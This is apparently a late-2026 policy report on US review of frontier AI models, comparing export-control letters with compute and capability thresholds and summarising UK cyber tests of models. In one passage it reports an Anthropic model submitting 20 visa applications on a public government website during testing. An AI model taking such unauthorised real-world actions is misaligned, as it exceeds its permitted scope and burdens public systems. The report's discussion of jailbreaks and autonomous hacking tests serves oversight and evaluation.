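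Secrecy could also make the framework less effective. People in the industry worried that companies that weren't at the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). At the same meeting, officials said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

Stan (2026) reported on September 9, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

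### Later models and the British testers

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have applied the framework to later models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The order envisages a phased release for covered frontier models, but OpenAI could have had its own reasons for one. Neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly identified any model as a covered frontier model.

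The best evidence of continuing review came from a dispute over Britain's access to new models. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute usually tests leading models before their release, and it had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

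Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior US official told Politico the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, US agencies expect to test every new frontier model first, whether or not the NSA has designated it under the order. Officials had not announced this policy when Trump signed the order, and its section 3 does not mention foreign testers.

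The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. This makes some sense if a new model can find unpatched flaws. But the British institute looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, so excluding it also removes experienced testers when a developer can most easily fix a problem.

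On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' account of the story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Is the process voluntary?

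The review is legally voluntary. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and no statute requires a company to submit a model before releasing it. The dispute is over whether a developer can realistically refuse.

Some critics regard the process as licensing in practice. They cite the June letter, which Anthropic received after it did not withdraw Fable as officials had asked, and Kessler's later remark about the "tools" BIS could use on companies that ignored the order's process. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the order's voluntary terms "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". OpenAI's experience fits that warning, since two weeks after the letter the company accepted officials approving its customers despite publicly objecting to it.

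Lutnick's remarks also make the White House's denials harder to accept. According to Axios' source, he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, though the phrasing may be the source's. He had also spoken publicly of approving Fable 5, but that model, unlike GPT-5.6, required a license at the time.

Defenders of the process can cite more than the disclaimer. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Developers have also supported government testing. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model should want to be confident in its safety claims. The wait was also short, with GPT-5.6 reaching the public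 less than two weeks after its preview began.

Praise from a company that needs the government's goodwill is weak evidence of what developers freely accept. The agreements they signed before the letter are better evidence. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements of their own. All five companies therefore accepted testing before any developer had lost a model to an export-control letter. This is good evidence that developers freely accept testing, but the agreements did not give the government a veto over their customers. The evidence that developers freely accept delays and customer lists is much weaker.

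Other critics think the process is too weak. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that no US law yet provides a predictable way to judge how secure these models are. He added that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, as TechCentral.ie reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attacked the rules for being both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

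On this view, the government has a problem if a developer never comes forward, because it cannot use the order to make the developer hand over a model for testing. Officials could send an is-informed letter, but they would first need to know enough about the model to be worried, and the letter would rest on the doubtful theory that access to a model is an export. A developer might challenge the letter in court, though it would risk losing months of sales while it did so.

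The process can be too coercive for some companies and too weak for others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to customers around the world and deal with federal agencies constantly, so they have a lot to lose from even a legally doubtful letter. A smaller developer that officials have never briefed might not know that the government would want to see its model. The clearest test would be a company that refused a request, released its model anyway and faced no consequences, but no such case appears to be public.

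In October the administration moved closer to a binding rule. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website during testing. The next day, October 9, a new White House AI task force announced that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

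The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Adding biosecurity would broaden the June order's test, which measures only what a model can do to computer systems.

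## How predictable are discretionary orders for the companies that must obey them?

Companies can rarely predict when an is-informed letter will arrive, how much it will cover or when it will end. In May and June 2025, BIS used such letters to stop American exports of chip-design software and ethane to China. It withdrew them in early July, while the two governments were negotiating over trade. The companies got no notice period, and at least one seems to have halted more business than it had to. The damage was uneven. One software company raised its annual forecast within weeks, while another missed a forecast it had issued the day before its letter came.

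### What rules and standards cost

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what counts as too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a judge decides afterward. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice between them in terms of cost. Rules are usually more expensive to create, since lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but standards are usually more expensive to follow and enforce, since each driver has to predict what a judge would call excessive and the judge has to decide again in every case.

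Whether a rule or a standard is better therefore depends partly on how often the law will apply. If a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves c each time somebody applies it, the rule becomes cheaper after W/c cases. A rule about rare conduct may never save enough to cover the extra cost of writing it, especially if the cases differ so much that the rule needs a long list of exceptions.

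Frontier AI has some features that favor rules and others that favor standards. Only a handful of companies develop it, so a clear rule would save far fewer people from guessing than a speed limit does. But those companies release models often. OpenAI and Anthropic alone began releasing four between September 3 and September 22, 2026. The models also differ, since one may be unusually good at hacking and the next at biology. On cost, this favors rules for questions that come up with every release, such as whether a developer must submit its model and how long officials may keep it. A standard makes more sense for dangers nobody has seen before.

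Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. For Anthropic, that would have meant knowing before the launch how well Fable's safeguards had to resist jailbreaks.

Before an is-informed letter arrives, the company faces a vague test, "unacceptable risk", which only officials apply. The letter then gives the company an instruction that should be about as precise as a rule. In 2025, though, much of the uncertainty remained after the letters had arrived.

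### The chip-design letters

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens.

On May 23, 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a license to supply EDA software and technology in two control-list categories if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to the company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* (2025). Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) reported that Siemens had confirmed the government informed the industry that day.

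Synopsys got its letter six days later, on May 29. The day before, Synopsys (2025) had reaffirmed its forecast of about $6.75 billion to $6.8 billion in revenue for the year, stating that it assumed export controls would not change. It suspended the forecast after receiving the letter.

The company then told its staff in China that, "based on our initial interpretation", the restrictions broadly prohibited sales of its products and services there. It blocked sales and deliveries, stopped taking orders and shut Chinese customers out of its support website, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). The halt also covered people working in China for foreign companies.

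By mid-June, Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs in China and had partly reopened the website, but it was still not selling its main design tools there. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), which relayed this from Reuters, does not explain why sales resumed. BIS may have clarified the letter, or the company's lawyers may have decided to read it more narrowly. Either way, Synopsys had probably stopped some sales it did not need to.

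*BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, called the letters a new use of the tool. BIS had usually named particular buyers, but here it treated all of China as the risk, as it had a month earlier in a letter to Nvidia. Chinese engineers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but suppliers could not send them updates or patches.

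On July 2, BIS withdrew the restrictions on Synopsys with immediate effect. It notified Cadence of the same change that day, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* (2025). The requirement had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

Cadence did well despite the restrictions. It had never suspended its forecast, and its *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025) reported that growth elsewhere had more than offset the "temporary restrictions". China's share of its revenue fell from 11 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, which implies that Chinese revenue dropped by very roughly $20 million in a quarter when total revenue was nearly $1.3 billion.

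Synopsys did worse, taking in $1.740 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in July after forecasting at least $1.755 billion before the letter. The real shortfall was larger, because the result included two weeks of sales from Ansys, a software company that Synopsys bought on July 17 and had left out of the forecast.

Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, attributed the miss mainly to the business that licenses ready-made circuit designs. The first of the three causes he listed was that the restrictions "disrupted design starts in China" (transcript in AllMind, *Q3 2025 Synopsys Inc Earnings Call*, 2025). Chang and Chen (2025) reported in *Synopsys' IP business underperforms in 3QFY25, announces 10% workforce reduction* that the company also had trouble with important chip-manufacturing customers and would cut a tenth of its workforce. A letter that lasted 34 days cannot explain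 all of this, but a chip project that a customer postpones or gives to another supplier does not come back on the day BIS lifts the restrictions. The design-licensing business was growing again by the summer of 2026, according to Synopsys (2026).

China's antitrust regulator reportedly held up approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys while the software restrictions were in force, and the purchase closed 15 days after BIS lifted them. If the reports are right, the letter exposed Synopsys to retaliation unrelated to whether its software reached the Chinese military.

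### Ethane that could sail but not land

Ethane comes from natural gas, and manufacturers use it mainly to make plastics. China buys nearly half of US ethane exports, all of it through two terminals on the Gulf Coast. Enterprise Products Partners runs one and Energy Transfer the other.

On the afternoon of Friday, May 23, 2025, BIS notified Enterprise Products Partners that it needed a license to ship ethane or butane to China, effective immediately. BIS cited the risk of military use, "with a specific concern" for China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Enterprise told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it could not tell whether it would get licenses in time, or at all.

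BIS soon dropped butane, and a new letter dated Sunday, June 1, covered only ethane. Two days later, BIS told Enterprise that it intended to deny emergency permission for three cargoes totaling about 2.2 million barrels. Enterprise had 20 days to object, according to Enterprise Products Partners' *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses to Export* (2025).

Energy Transfer received a letter on June 3, eleven days after Enterprise's first. Energy Transfer's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the same military reason in nearly the same words.

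By June 16, the letters had disrupted seven of the world's large ethane carriers, nearly a quarter of the fleet. Two held almost a million barrels each along the Gulf Coast, three waited empty, and two had gone to India instead of China. Chinese plants that can run only on ethane had already shut down. The US government's energy statistics agency reported these figures and cut its forecast of American ethane exports for 2025 and 2026 because of the letters (EIA 2025).

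The price of ethane in Texas fell to 18.75 cents a gallon on June 4, its lowest in nearly seven months. S&P Global reported that it rose to 21 cents the next day, after President Trump spoke with Chinese President Xi Jinping. BIS had not changed the letters, but traders were watching the trade talks.

*US ethane exports slump as China flows blocked* (Strahan, 2025) reported that market participants expected the dispute to be short, and they were right. Kirkland & Ellis had written in June that BIS might retract the software letters if the United States and China reached a détente, and EIA had said much the same about ethane. People outside the government could therefore make a fair guess about how the restrictions would end, but only by ignoring the reason BIS had given for them. An exporter that prepared by collecting proof of what its Chinese customers did with ethane would have been addressing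 the wrong issue.

On June 25, BIS gave Enterprise Products Partners permission to load ships with ethane, sail them abroad and anchor them in foreign ports, even if the cargo was meant for China. The company could not unload there without further approval. The text, which Enterprise published, does not indicate when that approval might come, so the company had to decide whether to send a tanker halfway around the world on the chance that it would.

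A week later, on July 2, BIS withdrew both companies' license requirements. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025) reported that they could now unload in China without seeking approval. According to Energy Transfer's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement had no end date and was to last until BIS revised or rescinded the letter or wrote the restriction into its regulations.

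### SMIC and the letter that became a listing

BIS turned an earlier set of letters into a public restriction. In September 2020, it told American suppliers that exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, posed an unacceptable risk of military use and needed licenses. SMIC denied any ties to the Chinese military and said it had received no official notice. On December 18, about 12 weeks after the letters, the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List.

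The listing was harsher than the letters in some ways, because it applied to every supplier and made licenses for the most advanced chipmaking equipment very hard to get. But it was also much easier to plan for. A supplier could look up which goods faced a presumption of denial and which officials would consider case by case, and it knew its American competitors were under the same restriction. SMIC could ask to be removed from the list through a published procedure.

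The four episodes compare as follows.

| Case | Notice | How long the letters lasted | Stated reason | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's suppliers, 2020 | None | About 12 weeks | Risk of military use | Public listing, which SMIC can petition to leave |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | None | 34 days (Synopsys), 40 days (Cadence) | Risk of military use | Withdrawal during trade talks |
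| Ethane, 2025 | None | 29 days (Energy Transfer), 40 days (Enterprise) | Risk of military use | Partial permission, then withdrawal during trade talks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Disputed talks that day | 18 days | Risk of military-intelligence use | Exemption, then withdrawal in return for commitments |

None of the letters lasted the 90 days that the government may take to decide a license application, so a company that applied on the first day might still have been waiting for a decision when its letter ended.

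### Stopping more than the letter requires

Synopsys's broad halt in May 2025 was sensible, because a company that stops too much loses some sales, while one that stops too little may face prosecution. In July 2025, the same month that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew its letter, Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million over earlier, unrelated exports. BIS imposed $95 million of this, and Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied organizations on the Entity List. The case therefore doesn't show that BIS punishes honest mistakes, but few lawyers who have seen a penalty of that size would advise a client to read an ambiguous letter narrowly.

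Some companies may hold back shipments before they receive any letter. The last US ethane cargo bound for China left Energy Transfer's terminal on May 23, the day Enterprise heard from BIS. The terminal had sent China roughly a shipload a week in 2024, but it sent none in the 11 days before Energy Transfer received its own letter. A Chinese company's carrier had been moored at the terminal since the previous week, according to OPIS's *US Ethane Exports at Risk after Enterprise Reveals Cargo Denials*. Energy Transfer may have guessed that it was next, or no shipment may have been due to leave. The company's filings do not show which.

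Companies also ask the government to clarify an order or to authorize exports despite it. Cadence asked BIS for clarification, and Synopsys told its staff that the halt would last until it received some. Both ethane exporters requested emergency authorization, which BIS refused. Already holding a license did not always protect a company, since Reuters reported that the government was revoking some suppliers' existing licenses at the same time.

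Much of what the public knows about the 2025 letters comes from companies' disclosures to investors. Publicly traded companies have to report events that could matter to shareholders, and four of the five recipients described here disclosed their letters within days. A privately held AI developer has no such duty. Anthropic announced its order anyway, but it would have been hard to hide that its newest models had stopped working.

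A supplier might also rewrite its contracts so that a government order excuses late or missing deliveries. That would be prudent for the operators of the ethane terminals, which have long-term agreements with Chinese plants, but there is little public evidence that any of these companies did it.

### What AI companies and their customers did

Anthropic's halt in June 2026 went further than Synopsys's because it also cut off the Americans the order did not cover. A halt is also harder on customers who use a product over the internet. During the 2025 dispute, Chinese chip designers could still run the software on their own machines, but Fable's customers lost access as soon as Anthropic switched it off, whatever contracts they had signed. Most of them could switch to another model that evening, though, while a plastics plant that runs only on ethane could not switch to another feedstock.

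Law firms quickly told customers what to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find all software that could call either model, including automated agents and tools that switch to the newest model by default. The firm warned that a customer might itself make a deemed export if a foreign employee's request reached a restricted model through an internal tool. It also suggested that customers record when they cut off access and which model they used instead.

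Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) recommended that companies design their systems to allow one model to be replaced with another. It also pointed out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had collected its users' nationalities, which gives developers a reason to gather personal data they would not otherwise collect.

The same article incorrectly said that Anthropic had received only verbal notice, not a written order. Lutnick had sent a letter, but the government had not published it, so the mistake is understandable. Still, at least one firm was advising clients about an order without knowing what form it took.

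This is all advice, and there is much less evidence of what customers did. Legion LegalTech sued, but no public survey appears to show how many companies added a second supplier or began checking their employees' nationalities. Among developers, OpenAI may have accepted limits on GPT-5.6 partly to avoid receiving a letter itself, although its cooperation with officials began earlier.

### The case for letters

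Supporters can argue that the letters are faster and narrower than a published rule, easier to undo, and harmless to companies that don't receive one. The record supports the claim about speed, since BIS stopped the software and ethane exports at once and later removed the restrictions in a day.

It also helps that BIS can easily reverse these orders. If it had put the software restriction into its regulations in May 2025, the restriction might have been harder to remove in July. Cadence's strong year suggests that a company can absorb a short interruption. But BIS can undo only the legal requirement. It could not restart stalled Chinese design projects or make up for the weeks loaded tankers spent at anchor.

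The software and ethane letters weaken the claim that letters are narrow. BIS sent the software letters to companies that together held about three-quarters of the world market, and the ethane letters to the operators of both terminals that served China. In effect, it made two industry-wide rules without publishing either. The letters did not bind smaller software companies, although a published rule would have. For the large ones, a letter differed from a rule mainly in that they could not read it in advance or comment on it, and their competitors received it on different days.

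Letters are better suited to a real emergency. If BIS learns that a cargo is going to a weapons plant, a letter to the shipper is much better than a rule issued after the cargo arrives, and it doesn't burden other exporters. In that case, the official knows something specific about the buyer, and the company can see what would resolve the concern, either a different customer or proof that this one is harmless. The 2025 letters had neither feature. The June 2026 letter came closer because a specific jailbreak had prompted it, but Anthropic still could not tell from the letter what fix would be enough.

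Published rules can also change suddenly. The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, and whatever they had spent preparing was wasted. But companies had had four months to read the rule, estimate what it would cost them and argue against it. Because the change removed a restriction, no company had to withdraw a product or turn a ship around.

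## How well do fixed criteria pick out dangerous models?

Fixed criteria pick out dangerous AI models only roughly. Laws in California, New York and the European Union use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can check before training whether a model will cross it, but in 2026 several leading models fell below the American threshold. A capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in a specified test, measures danger more directly. But it is slower and more expensive to apply, and a model that falls below it may still be dangerous.

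With a published criterion of either kind, Anthropic could have known before June 9 whether Fable 5 needed review. That would have made the government's actions more predictable, but it would have made the public safer only if the criterion picked out the dangerous models.

### Compute thresholds in law

The usual American threshold, 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the threshold.

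California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. The analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers with less revenue need only publish a high-level report. Developers must also report certain safety incidents, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

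New York's RAISE Act originally applied to a model only if its computing had also cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers dropped that condition and copied California's two tiers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law.

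The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### A threshold in export law

The US government has put a compute threshold into export law once. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also left out closed models less powerful than the best openly published one, since controlling them would achieve little while anyone could download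 something better.

In May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, though BIS did not remove the entry for weights until November 2026. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule sorted friendly countries into tiers. Those complaints were mostly about chips and diplomacy, so the repeal is not much evidence for or against 10^26 as a way to select models.

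| Measure | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces its risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The developer publishes safety information, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, with the same two tiers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
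| AI Diffusion Rule | At least 10^26, unpublished weights only | The developer may need a license to export the weights | Never enforced |

The Diffusion Rule was much narrower than the letter Anthropic received in June 2026, because it covered copies of the weights but not the use of a model over the internet. A developer could also have worked out in advance whether the rule covered its model.

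### How to count the operations

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula counts only these "active" ones.

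A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is nearly ten times the European threshold but 4 percent below the American one. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over the American threshold of 10^26, though nobody would expect that extra training to make it dangerous.

The example covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Computation in this stage also counts under SB 53. Writing a practice answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from the answer takes about six more. If both count, roughly 1.25 trillion tokens of practice would put the example above the threshold.

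No law in the table counts the computation people use on a model after training. A user can often get better results from the same model by giving it more time to reason or letting it try again. The model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much computation the user gives it, even though its training total stays the same.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about how developers could measure and limit AI progress. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and notes that Anthropic's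 count of operations includes reinforcement learning.

Models below the 10^26 FLOP threshold had been competitive before. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The disclosure is good evidence that the 10^26 threshold misses some frontier models, but weaker evidence that it misses the most dangerous ones, because the disclosure's "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable could both have used more than 10^26. If they did, the American threshold would have picked out the two models that worried officials in June.

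Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers now get more out of each operation, and he thinks one could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. Nesov's reply illustrates the effect. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and training has since become three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26, and after another threefold improvement would need only about 3 × 10^25.

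Computing power still matters a great deal, but much of it goes into finding better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies run many experiments before committing to a long and expensive training run, and a threshold for the final run doesn't count those experiments. It also reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller rivals, so more computing power doesn't reliably mean a more capable model.

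Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the scope of regulation. That claim is harder to check than the one about Claude, because METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the incident as one involving OpenAI, and Anthropic says it cannot see other developers' training data.

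David Sacks, the former White House AI official who had defended the June letter, opposes the lower threshold. When a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold circulated in Congress in October, he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed this figure is too high for most of its 2026 models, though it could be right for some of the largest models from other developers.

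Sacks and McCandlish each describe a real weakness. A growing number of ordinary companies will cross any fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, and increasingly capable models will fall below it as training gets more efficient. Lowering the threshold would catch those models for a while, but it would also catch more ordinary companies. A revenue test like California's would protect small companies from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model.

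### Would a different number work better?

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under his proposal, a developer would not cross an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Pretraining loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A developer can also measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins.

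Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out whatever the model learns in that later stage. 机器之心 reports his comparison of four older OpenAI models, using OpenAI's own loss figures and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

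A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the scores itself, but the pattern fits outside evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its original version of the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time leading developers turned to reinforcement learning.

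Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of what the finished model can do. A regulator that did this would be moving toward a capability threshold.

### A capability threshold in practice

A developer or regulator sets a capability threshold by describing a dangerous ability, designing a test for it, and deciding what result would meet the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers specify such abilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about training or release. For biological weapons, testers might ask one group of novices to carry out a simulated series of steps with the model and another group to do so without it, then compare their success rates.

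OpenAI says a model qualifies for its "Critical" rating for hacking ability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test called Zero Energy, which bears mainly on the second route. It measured whether a model could discover and complete an attack on a simulated company network by itself. The network took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had "no intentionally planted route to compromise",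 according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
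| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence of its ability on this network. If its true success rate were 78 percent and the runs were independent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

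The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" real systems in one case and to hardened targets in general in the other, while AISI tested one simulation. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. That conclusion is reasonable, but someone still had to decide how well one simulation could represent the broad range of targets in the definition.

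The test is also relevant to the summer's disagreement over GPT-5.6. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that the model did not reach Critical. But US officials may still have been right to be cautious, since a model could help human attackers a great deal even if it can't break into a hardened network alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the Critical rating. When it could not rule out that rating for the earlier Astra model, it expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls. A company can therefore treat a capability threshold as a reason for stronger precautions rather than as a ban.

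### How the setup changes the score

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. This is the right way to find out what a model can do if someone steals it or gets past its safeguards, but the test doesn't measure what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

That difference was central to the dispute over Fable 5. Fable and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model, so a test without safeguards would have put them in the same category, and Anthropic could have known before the launch that both needed review. But on June 12, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough for public release. To settle that, they would have needed a second criterion, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to withstand.

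An attack can be easier on the simulated network than on a real one. AISI has acknowledged that its test networks lack active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. A setup error in Zero Energy also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A real security team might have noticed the intruder during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed.

Other testing choices can make a model look weaker. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It would have met a threshold that required one success, but not one that required success in most attempts. AISI also reports progress by the number of tokens a model has used, up to 100 million in some runs, because a model that is stuck at 10 million may get further with more. A legal threshold would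 have to specify both how many attempts must succeed and how many tokens the model can use.

Tests of the same model can also give quite different impressions of it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used tasks on real software and hardware, along with other exercises. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, and solved none at the "Elite" level. The same model never failed a completed run on Zero Energy. It also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty don't reliably predict where a model will fail.

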